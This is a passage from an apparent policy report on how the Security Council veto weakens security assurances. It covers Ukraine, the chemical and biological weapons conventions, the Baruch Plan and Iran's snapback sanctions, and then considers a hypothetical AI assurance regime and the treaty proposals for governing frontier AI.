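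The obvious source of compensation is Russian state money that European governments have frozen. Powers (2026), in *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational*, reported that members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had proposed using about €200 billion of it (about $230 billion). That is roughly two-fifths of the World Bank's $588 billion estimate of the cost of rebuilding Ukraine, which is not the same as the total claimants might win. A committee of the same assembly also wants governments to use Russian assets for compensation that the European Court of Human Rights may award Ukraine, according to PACE's *Russian assets should be used to pay Ukraine potentially 'billions' in compensation*. But governments are considering other ways of using the assets to support Ukraine, and any money used in those ways would not be available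 for compensation.

Naiduk (2026) reported in September, in *War compensations for Ukrainians*, that Ukrainians affected by the war had received no compensation after more than four years. Ukraine's envoy to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, said that trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first payment. Even this limited progress is partly due to Russia's large reserves in countries that support Ukraine. If an attacker kept its money at home, its victim could have an equally good register but no funds to collect from.

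### Attempts to restrain the veto

On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a proposal by Liechtenstein that every veto lead to an Assembly debate. The Assembly's president must convene the debate within ten working days of the veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the list of speakers but doesn't have to speak.

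The rule has made vetoes more public. In the first debate under the rule, in June 2022, China and Russia explained their vetoes of new sanctions on North Korea. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members no longer have to request a debate. But there is little sign that the rule has prevented any vetoes, and the Assembly does not have to adopt anything. Uniting for Peace would be faster and more useful for the victim of a nuclear attack.

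In 2013 France proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and Mexico joined the effort in 2015. A related code of conduct from the same year asks all Council members, permanent and elected, not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than a hundred states support each initiative. Among the permanent members, France supports both and Britain has signed the code, but these two had already stopped using the veto. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither initiative.

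A nuclear strike on a city would very probably count as a mass atrocity, but a nuclear threat might not. The original French proposal also exempted cases affecting a permanent member's vital national interests. Any government that had used a nuclear weapon, or was protecting another that had, would surely claim such interests were at stake.

Other governments have tried to revive the Charter's duty for parties to a dispute to abstain. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states promised to respect the Charter's rules on Council voting and named the paragraph containing that duty. Five months later, Russia vetoed two amendments to a Council resolution on its war in Ukraine. One referred to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the other called for a just peace in line with the Charter. The United Nations (2025) reported that they received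 nine and eleven votes in favour, so both would have passed if Russia had abstained. The resolution contained no enforcement measures, which made this a good case for applying the duty, but the Council still counted Russia's votes.

Kirill Logvinov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, said that Russia would never agree to restrict the veto, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Serbia reported on 4 November 2026. He called the veto a burden and a special responsibility that helps states reach lasting compromises, and blamed Western governments for the UN's ineffectiveness. Putin had earlier argued that the veto helps keep conflicts between the largest military powers from becoming open war.

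The fear of a great-power war hardly explains a veto on a sentence about Ukraine's borders. But Russia can block any Charter amendment to limit the veto, because amendments need ratification by all five permanent members. If the other four voluntarily limited their use of the veto, this would still help a victim whose attacker one of them might otherwise protect, though it would not prevent a Russian veto.

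### Which promised help survives

Other UN bodies can still carry out the kind of investigation mentioned in paragraph 4 of Resolution 984. On 4 March 2022, a week after Russia's veto, the Human Rights Council, whose 47 elected member states have no veto, agreed to set up a commission of inquiry on Ukraine. The commission can collect evidence and name those responsible, but it cannot make Russia let its investigators in.

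| Promised help | What survives a veto | Who must agree | What happened over Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate assistance and self-defence (paragraphs 7 and 9) | All of it, if anyone offers | The victim and each helper | Military aid within days, but no NATO troops in the fighting |
| Medical and humanitarian aid (paragraph 5) | Most of it | The victim, the donors and whoever controls the ground | A UN appeal in four days and a convoy to the east in three weeks |
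| Investigation (paragraph 4) | An inquiry without powers of compulsion | A majority in the Human Rights Council or two-thirds of those voting in the Assembly | An inquiry approved in a week |
| Restoring peace (paragraph 4) | Recommendations | Two-thirds of those voting in the Assembly | A demand for withdrawal in five days, which Russia ignored |
| Compensation (paragraph 6) | A record of claims and, later, awards | The participating states, then Russia or the holders of its assets | Claims opened after 26 months, with no payment yet |

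After a veto, the Council cannot impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or order the aggressor to stop fighting or pay compensation. The victim can still get help from friendly governments, but only help they could have given without Resolution 984. Ukraine had many such friends, several of them rich and well armed. A state without them would depend much more on the Council, and a veto would leave it with little beyond humanitarian aid and a favourable vote in the General Assembly.

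## How have other agreements handled the veto?

Two agreements get round the veto, each for a limited purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an elected body with no veto can send protective equipment and medicine to a country under chemical attack. Under Resolution 2231, on Iran's nuclear programme, UN sanctions returned in September 2025 without a new vote to impose them. The Biological Weapons Convention still leaves the decision on assistance to the Security Council. In 1946 the United States proposed abolishing the veto over punishment for atomic violations, but the proposal never took effect.

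### Biological weapons: help after a Council decision

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate. Under Article VII, each party "undertakes to provide or support assistance" to any other party that asks, but only "if the Security Council decides that such Party has been exposed to danger" because of a violation. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) quotes the article in full in *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*.

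Article VII is stronger than Resolution 984 in one respect. It requires every party to give the victim some help once the Council has made its finding, whereas Resolution 984 never requires anyone to help. The help required could still be small, since the article sets no minimum.

Any permanent member can veto the finding, and the Council has no deadline for making it. The Council would also have to decide that someone had broken the convention. Nobody would doubt the cause of a nuclear explosion, but an outbreak of disease might be natural. Investigators could need months to show that it was not, while the victims would need drugs and vaccines within days. A permanent member protecting the suspect could cite uncertainty about the cause instead of defending the attack.

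Article VII is therefore an assurance that depends on the Council, like Resolution 984. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, called it one of the convention's "more obscure provisions". No state has ever invoked it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party that suspects a violation complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. All parties undertake to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. No party used the article until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons programmes in Ukraine.

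Russia began with formal consultations among the parties in September. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) called them inconclusive because the parties reached no consensus, although a large majority of participants rejected the accusations. On 24 October, according to Security Council Report, Russia complained to the Council that the two governments had not given the "necessary explanations". It attached a draft resolution to create a fifteen-member commission of inquiry, which would have reported by 30 November.

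The Council voted on the draft on 2 November. Arms Control Association's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022) reported that only China and Russia supported it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022) attributed the defeat to the lack of nine votes in favour, so the three negative votes did not count as vetoes. If seven elected members had supported the draft, the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

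Norway's deputy ambassador, Trine Heimerback (2022), explained in *SC* that Norway abstained to avoid setting a negative precedent for later requests made in good faith under the procedure. She said the Russian documents consisted mostly of assertions and interpretations.

Russia's evidence persuaded few governments, so the vote is a poor guide to how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint. But it is another case of members ignoring the duty to abstain, since Russia and the United States both voted although both were arguably parties to a dispute. If a state had good evidence of a Russian biological attack, Russia could veto the investigation in the same way.

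Any UN member can also ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and he can begin without a Council vote, as he did in Syria in 2013. His investigators need the host country's permission to enter, and they examine only alleged use, not secret production. Their report would not count as the Council decision that Article VII requires.

### Talks on helping without the Council

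Article VII does not stop a government from helping before the Council decides. The parties have said at several review conferences that states could send emergency assistance on request while the Council is still considering the case. South Africa has proposed guidelines for making such a request, and France and India have proposed a database of available help. These measures could save time, but they would not oblige any state to provide help.

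In the 1990s, negotiators drafted a more ambitious arrangement, a protocol to the BWC with its own article on assistance. The October 1999 text, which Pearson and Sims reproduced, included a definition of assistance that closely followed the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft protocol.

The BWC parties set up a working group on seven topics, including assistance under Article VII, at their 2022 review conference. The group held its ninth session in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) noted that delegates still had much to do before their December deadline. According to CBW Events, Russia has long wanted to keep peacetime cooperation in biology clearly separate from preparation for a humanitarian response under Article VII. The session ended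 on 21 August with only a brief procedural report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) recorded that the secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the main draft six days later.

The parties to the BWC could amend Article VII more easily than NPT members could amend their treaty. Once a majority of parties accept an amendment, it takes effect for the states that accept it. No permanent member could legally prevent the other parties from promising to help before the Council decides. But the parties work by consensus at their meetings, so a government can usually keep a proposal it dislikes out of the final text.

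### Chemical weapons: help by majority vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has its own institution, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The parties elect the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council for two-year terms, and no member has a veto or a guaranteed seat. In November 2023, Russia lost the election to keep its seat, and Ukraine won one.

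OPCW's *Article X. Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons* allows a party to request help if it "considers" that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or has used riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. A party can also request help if another state threatens it with conduct that the convention prohibits. The request must include supporting information, but the procedure can start without any other government agreeing that an attack occurred.

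| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The OPCW's Director-General sends the request to the Executive Council and all parties |
| 12 hours after the request | States that have volunteered emergency aid dispatch it |
| 24 hours after the request | The Director-General begins an investigation |
| 72 hours for the investigation | The Director-General reports the findings, or an interim report if the work needs more time |
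| 24 hours after the report | The Executive Council meets |
| 24 hours after that | The Executive Council decides by simple majority whether to send further aid |

If the investigation begins at the last permitted moment and takes the full 72 hours, the Executive Council must decide within six days of the request (24 + 72 + 24 + 24 = 144 hours). The Director-General can extend the investigation any number of times, by up to 72 hours each time, so a difficult case could take much longer. The twelve-hour rule most naturally applies to dispatching the aid, but a government could read it as a deadline for forwarding the request.

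Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, some help can go out before the Executive Council votes. Besides the aid from volunteers, the Director-General must take emergency measures if there is sufficient proof that chemical weapons have harmed people and immediate action is indispensable. He uses resources the parties have already set aside and need only keep the Executive Council informed, so a hostile majority could refuse further aid but not this initial help.

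The parties also accept a duty before any attack occurs. Each must contribute to a voluntary fund, agree with the OPCW on what it will supply, or declare what help it might offer. A state that later cannot supply what it declared must still provide assistance. The duty is modest, since a government could satisfy it with a small payment to the fund, but a later vote cannot cancel it.

### What the OPCW cannot provide

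Assistance under Article X means protection against chemical weapons: detectors and alarms, protective and decontamination equipment, antidotes and other medical treatment, and advice. It does not include troops, weapons, sanctions or compensation, so the OPCW could not use it to force an attacker to stop.

This probably explains why governments accepted a majority vote. Sending gas masks carries little risk of war, so the great powers' 1945 case for the veto is much weaker here.

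The OPCW has to refer a grave case to the United Nations for coercive measures, and the veto applies again there. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. Later that year, Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that had identified those responsible for some of the attacks. The OPCW's members responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The members used majority votes to recover the power to assign blame that Russia's veto had taken away, but they could not replace the vetoed sanctions.

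The OPCW has used Article X mainly to train emergency responders and help states prepare, and also to assist Ukraine during the war with Russia. The Executive Council does not seem to have voted on any request, so nobody knows whether it would meet its deadlines after a large attack.

Governments that wanted the OPCW to examine an incident have often asked for technical help under Article VIII instead. The United Kingdom did this after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury. Ukraine did it in 2024, and OPCW laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples from near the front line. In its report, the OPCW did not say who had used it.

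### The Baruch Plan

The most direct attempt to remove the veto came before any of these treaties existed. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for controlling atomic energy to a twelve-member UN commission, in a speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

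Baruch listed five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb illegally to obstructing the authority's work. He wanted governments to agree on the penalties beforehand and make them as immediate and certain as possible. Because a veto could block punishment, he demanded an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

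He also recognised the problem that security assurances are meant to solve. He said a country giving up "winning weapons" would need a guarantee of safety against atomic violators, and perhaps against other weapons and war itself. But he did not explain who would defend that country, which body would vote on punishment, or what majority the vote would require.

Peter Kihss (1946), in *1946*, a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, summarised the commission's report that December. The commission recommended that the authority report serious violations to the treaty's parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. A grave violation might also give rise to the right of self-defence, which would have allowed other countries to act if the Council did not, but would not have required them to.

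### The Soviet objection

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch within days with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. This reversed the sequence in the American plan, because the United States would have had to give up its bombs before a full system of control was in place.

In the commission's final debate, on 30 December, Gromyko said that ending the veto over punishment would undermine the unanimity of the five great powers and contradict the Charter, but he accepted majority voting for the inspectors' ordinary decisions. Kihss reported that the veto over punishment was the only major item on which the members differed, though they also disagreed about when the United States would disarm.

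The legal objection could be answered, since governments can promise how they will use their votes, but the political objection was harder to meet. The commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without a veto, the Soviet government could expect a similar majority to decide whether it had broken the rules.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so Baruch needed Soviet consent to remove the Soviet veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives the veto as the immediate reason the plan was not adopted, but its evidence suggests that a compromise on voting would not have been enough. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

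The United States was no more willing to give up its bombs without the controls it wanted. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history. Baruch's manner had not helped. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that he gave Gromyko three days to agree. It also criticised his emphasis on punishment as unrealistic, arguing that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished whatever it had signed. A majority vote could have declared the Soviet Union guilty, but enforcing the penalty might have required a war.

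### Iran: sanctions that return by default

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council had imposed its sanctions between 2006 and 2010. If it lifted them and Iran then broke the agreement, Russia or China could veto any attempt to reimpose them.

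The Council dealt with this in Resolution 2231 by deciding in advance that the sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call the procedure "snapback". The full text appears in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and paragraphs 11 to 13 work as follows:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
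2. If no Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification. The draft needs nine votes and can be vetoed like any other.
4. If the Council has not adopted it, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The notifying state can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the problem has been resolved.

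A veto would therefore restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Refusing to hold the vote would not help Iran either, because the sanctions would return whenever the Council failed to adopt the draft. The notifying state only had to believe that a violation had occurred, and no inspector or court had to confirm it.

The procedure resembles the automatic response that Algeria's Lamamra wanted in 1995. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 2231, so Russia and China gave up their power to block these sanctions before they had a specific reason to use it. They gave up relatively little, because they had accepted the same sanctions before, the target was another country, and the procedure would expire after ten years. In paragraph 27, the Council also declared that the agreement set no precedent for any other state.

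### Who may start the procedure?

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant and gave it "a fixed right" to start the procedure. Most Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, replied that a state that had left the agreement could not use snapback. The Council's president took no action. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but most other governments did not act on the announcement.

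France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had remained in the agreement, made their own notification on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits since 2019. Iran's defenders blamed the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits. The three governments also faced a deadline of 18 October, when the resolution was due to expire. The British delegate said they had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

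The Council voted on 19 September, the twenty-second day. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief for Iran, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the relief for six months, and their draft failed by the same numbers, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

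Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so they would have failed even without a veto. What mattered was that Resolution 2231 had changed the default. Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions under the usual rules, but to stop the old ones from returning under Resolution 2231, they needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so some sources give the date as 28 September.

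### The dispute over validity

Russia and China do not accept that this happened. Russia argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and so could not rely on the procedure (United Nations, 2025). This argument is serious because the International Court of Justice, in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, recognised the principle that a party that fails to fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Russia and China also maintain that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished considering Iran's nuclear programme.

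The European governments have the stronger case on the text. Paragraph 11 requires a notification from a participant and sets no condition on that participant's own conduct. Under paragraph 9, the October expiry would not occur if the old sanctions had already returned. The Russian and Chinese argument about expiry therefore holds only if the notification was invalid.

The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions restored and has reinstated the sanctions committee's web page and sanctions list. Iran's Mission to the UN says the Secretariat has no authority to decide whether they are restored. No court has ruled on the question, and Council members have continued to act on opposite views of the law.

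### Sanctions without Russian and Chinese cooperation

The dispute has damaged the sanctions committee most. The committee includes every Council member and works by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) described a draft report on the committee's work up to June 2026. The committee had not met in more than eight months. It had received thirteen requests to exempt money from the asset freeze, and each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. It had not approved an American update to the sanctions list or any of the eight experts proposed to monitor compliance, apparently because China and Russia objected. China and Russia then objected to the draft report as well.

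China and Russia could not keep the matter off the Council's agenda. Eleven members voted to hold the June meeting and only those two voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions while the committee could not.

The disagreement also spread to the Council's other work. By August 2026, members had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead the Council's committees that year, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). The ten elected members and the five countries about to join the Council called it the longest such delay in its history.

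Snapback had restored the expert panel along with the sanctions, but extending the panel's mandate beyond 26 September required a new decision, which was subject to the ordinary veto. Russia and China vetoed the extension in September. The panel had never had any members. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that one possibility was a monitoring team outside the UN, involving France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments had created a similar team after Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

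Russia may also have ignored the restored arms restrictions. The United States accused it of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in an editorial published by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Russia would answer that the UN restrictions were no longer in force.

The automatic procedure still led the European Union to restore its own sanctions within days, and governments that accept the procedure now have a legal duty to enforce the UN measures. But Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, do not accept it, which leaves a large gap in enforcement.

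### The four designs compared

A veto defeats an assurance when all three conditions in the table hold. For the Baruch Plan and Resolution 2231, "help" means enforcement against a violator, since neither was designed mainly to aid a victim.

| Design | Is a likely attacker or its protector among the guarantors? | Does help need that guarantor's consent? | Does every duty to help disappear if the Council fails to decide? |
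|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | Yes. All five permanent members are parties. | Yes | Yes. States may help but do not have to. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | Yes. All five permanent members are parties. | No for protective aid, but yes for UN sanctions | No. Each party must contribute in some form, and the Director-General can send emergency aid without a vote. |
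| Baruch Plan, as proposed | Yes. The great powers would have joined. | No | Probably. Other states could have acted in self-defence, but the plan did not oblige them to. |
| Resolution 2231 | Yes. Russia and China have protected Iran. | No for the return of sanctions, but yes for the committee and the expert panel's renewal | No. The sanctions bind all UN members if the Council does nothing, though Russia and China deny that they returned. |

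## Would an AI assurance regime have the same weakness?

An AI assurance regime that relied on the Security Council would share the weakness of Resolution 984, probably in a worse form, because both countries that lead in AI have a veto. This hypothetical regime, which no government has publicly offered, would protect states that forgo frontier AI development, which means building general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build.

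Such a state would want a negative assurance that the guarantors would not use advanced AI to attack or coerce it, for instance by threatening to disable its power grid. It would also want a positive assurance of help if anyone attacked or coerced it with advanced AI. The help might be a warning, repairs to damaged networks, access to defensive AI, sanctions on the attacker or military force. In return, the state would not train frontier models and would let inspectors verify this.

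Most countries would be giving up an option they have never used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that influences how companies deploy AI but has no frontier developer of its own, and distinguishes these jurisdictions from the United States and China. Such a country is more like the typical NPT member, which never had a bomb programme, than like Ukraine, which had warheads on its territory. It therefore has less to trade for a promise of protection than Ukraine did.

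### Pieces of a proposal

In AI policy, "assurance" usually means proof that the other side is complying. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the word this way and quotes US Vice President JD Vance on whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Verification could answer that worry, but a state with perfect proof that everyone was complying could still have nobody to defend it later.

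*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the closest thing to a non-use promise. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would do this out of self-interest, to stop a frightened rival from attacking first, and the rival would not have to give up AI development in return. A small state that has renounced frontier AI poses no such danger, so on this reasoning Washington has much less cause to reassure it.

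*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever won the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They would have to sign before either side won, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. The agreement would need a separate clause to cover other countries.

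Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers not to pursue frontier AI development, since catching up with the United States looks very hard, and to keep their economic and military leverage. It also wants superintelligence built so that it refuses to crush them. Middle powers would then stay out of the race because they expect to lose, and nobody would owe them anything in return.

Promises of help are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty under which every party, including the United States and China, would stop advancing towards superintelligence. They mention "security" as a benefit that might attract members, but their articles on disputes and enforcement do not oblige anyone to defend a member. *The Coalition*, by their employer, the Machine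 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts a coalition of this sort with mutual defence agreements such as NATO, on the ground that a coalition exists to defeat a threat rather than deter one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions. One is what might move countries from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to reaching a verified agreement. The paper includes "mechanisms for credible non-aggression" as a possible answer that still needs to be worked out.

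### Two leaders with two vetoes

The strongest public AI models in December 2026 came from three American companies: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next country.

A useful guarantor would need to be able to detect an advanced AI attack, stop it or repair the damage. The US and Chinese governments are best placed to do this, but they are also best placed to carry out such an attack. Both can veto the Council's response, whereas four of the nine nuclear-armed states cannot. France, Russia and the United Kingdom could also block a response.

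The first of the three conditions for failure, that a likely attacker is among the guarantors, would almost certainly be met. The second, that help needs the attacker's consent, would be met for any help that required a Council decision. The third would depend on whether the guarantors also accepted a duty to act on their own, which none of the five did in 1995.

A seven-month lead limits the problem in one way, because a hostile neighbour or a criminal group could do serious harm with a model that is several months old. The United States and China might both want to help the victim of such an attack, and neither would have an obvious reason to veto that help. Elaraby's reading of Resolution 984, as a promise meant to cover attackers outside the five permanent members, is a stronger defence here because far more groups can obtain a capable AI model than a nuclear weapon. But that promise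 would still not cover attacks by the United States or China, the two governments that could do the most damage.

A state attacked with AI would also have fewer powers to turn to for help. If one of the five nuclear guarantors attacks, four others remain. If the United States or China attacked with frontier AI, the other would be the only government left with comparable systems. It might be eager to help against its rival, but a small state might hesitate to let that power's engineers into its networks.

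### Who could block a response?

Four proposals show how a promise of protection might work, although their main purpose is to control dangerous development. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring. Finke assumes a treaty among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement that would allow exports of advanced chips only to states that meet the agency's standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with a built-in, tamper-resistant processor that could verify or enforce agreed rules.

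| Proposal | Who finds a breach? | Who decides the response? | Can one power block it? | Does the Security Council have a role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | An executive council, initially the United States and China | The same council, though any party may also act alone | Yes, in the council. No, if a party acts alone. | An appeal to it is one optional step before force |
| Finke | No designated body, so signatories would judge one another | Each signatory, with loss of reputation as the main penalty | There is no joint decision to block | Possibly, if a signatory takes the violation there |
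| Belfield | The agency, through monitoring and audits | Chip-exporting states, by refusing to supply | A major supplier could undercut the penalty by selling anyway | Export controls do not need its approval |
| Aarne and Petrie | The chips, with governments watching for tampering | The installed rules, with retaliation by governments as a supplement | One approver can block new rules but cannot cancel existing ones | The chips would apply the rules without it |

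Under the draft treaty, a small member that suspected the United States or China of a breach would first notify the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the member could ask the executive council to settle the matter or order an inspection at short notice. The council acts only by consensus, and the voting rules make no exception for an accused member. Even if the council approved an inspection, the accused government would have a say in choosing the inspectors.

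This arrangement has the main features of the Security Council's problem, with two vetoes instead of five. Scher and colleagues give two practical reasons for it: no agreement is viable without both countries, and a small council can change the rules quickly. The sponsors of the San Francisco conference made much the same case for their veto in 1945.

The treaty provides a way round a deadlock. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without a vote, ranging from sabotaging computers to destroying data centres. Except in emergencies, milder measures should come first, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft relies on Article 51 of the Charter, and like self-defence under that article, the arrangement obliges nobody to act. It would be of little use to a small country with a complaint about American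 or Chinese data centres.

It also may not cover an attack with an existing model, because the treaty's main limits apply to training, chips and research. A government that used a model it already had to attack a member's banks might break other international law without crossing any of those limits. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that, as of mid-2025, had been trained with more computation than the treaty would allow for new ones. Their owners could keep using them but could not retrain them heavily. The leaders would therefore keep much of their head start, even though, unlike the nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, they would have accepted the same ban as everyone else.

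An assured state might even need protection from the treaty's own enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as one precedent for Protective Actions. Suppose the United States wrongly accused a member of hiding a training project and bombed the site. Other members would have agreed not to retaliate against necessary and proportionate action. The executive council would review the strike afterwards, but the United States could block a finding against itself.

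Finke's treaty has no executive council that a great power could obstruct, but it also has little else to restrain one. Finke assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so a government would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The treaty would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when the parties could safely relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

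A signatory could also leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest recorded construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months, so that signatories could stay ahead of an outsider that started building. Four months is very short for a state that relies on the treaty for protection. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve months, and a country that had stayed out of frontier AI would also need chips and experienced researchers.

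Belfield would use access to chips as the inducement. The chip supply chain is unusually concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps, so refusing to supply a country could hurt it badly. This penalty would work on most assured states, because they would import their chips, but it would do little against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. Belfield models the agency on the IAEA, whose statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. If the agency copied this rule, a permanent member could veto the Council's response.

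In Aarne and Petrie's design, a veto could protect the assured state. Under their "sovereignty guarantees", a leading state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons that threaten them. If chips could enforce such a rule, changing it would require cryptographic signatures from every approver, so a guarantor could not quietly withdraw its promise. The approvers would probably be the major states or blocs, and smaller states might act together as a single approver.

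Each version of the rules would still expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if nothing replaced it. A majority could extend the existing version, so that no single approver could extract concessions by threatening to let the chips lock. Resolution 2231 was similar because the original deal also set out what would happen if the parties disagreed.

Aarne and Petrie call the defence-only version of this guarantee one of the most speculative ideas in their report. A chip would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone, and more trouble detecting whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. They also describe how the veto could become dangerous if a state secretly defeated the restrictions on its own chips. That state could then refuse to sign any change for others and remain the only one free of the rules.

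### What governments have agreed so far

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had supported the idea of an international AI agency in 2023, according to Belfield. The appeal creates no duty to assist anyone. A framework written as a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and China could each veto one proposed as a Council resolution.

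Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

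The alerts are the closest thing to assistance in either initiative. A prompt warning could help a government protect its networks, but a promise to share alerts does not oblige anyone to repair the damage or oppose the attacker. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, so the two governments whose restraint would matter most have not made even that promise.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

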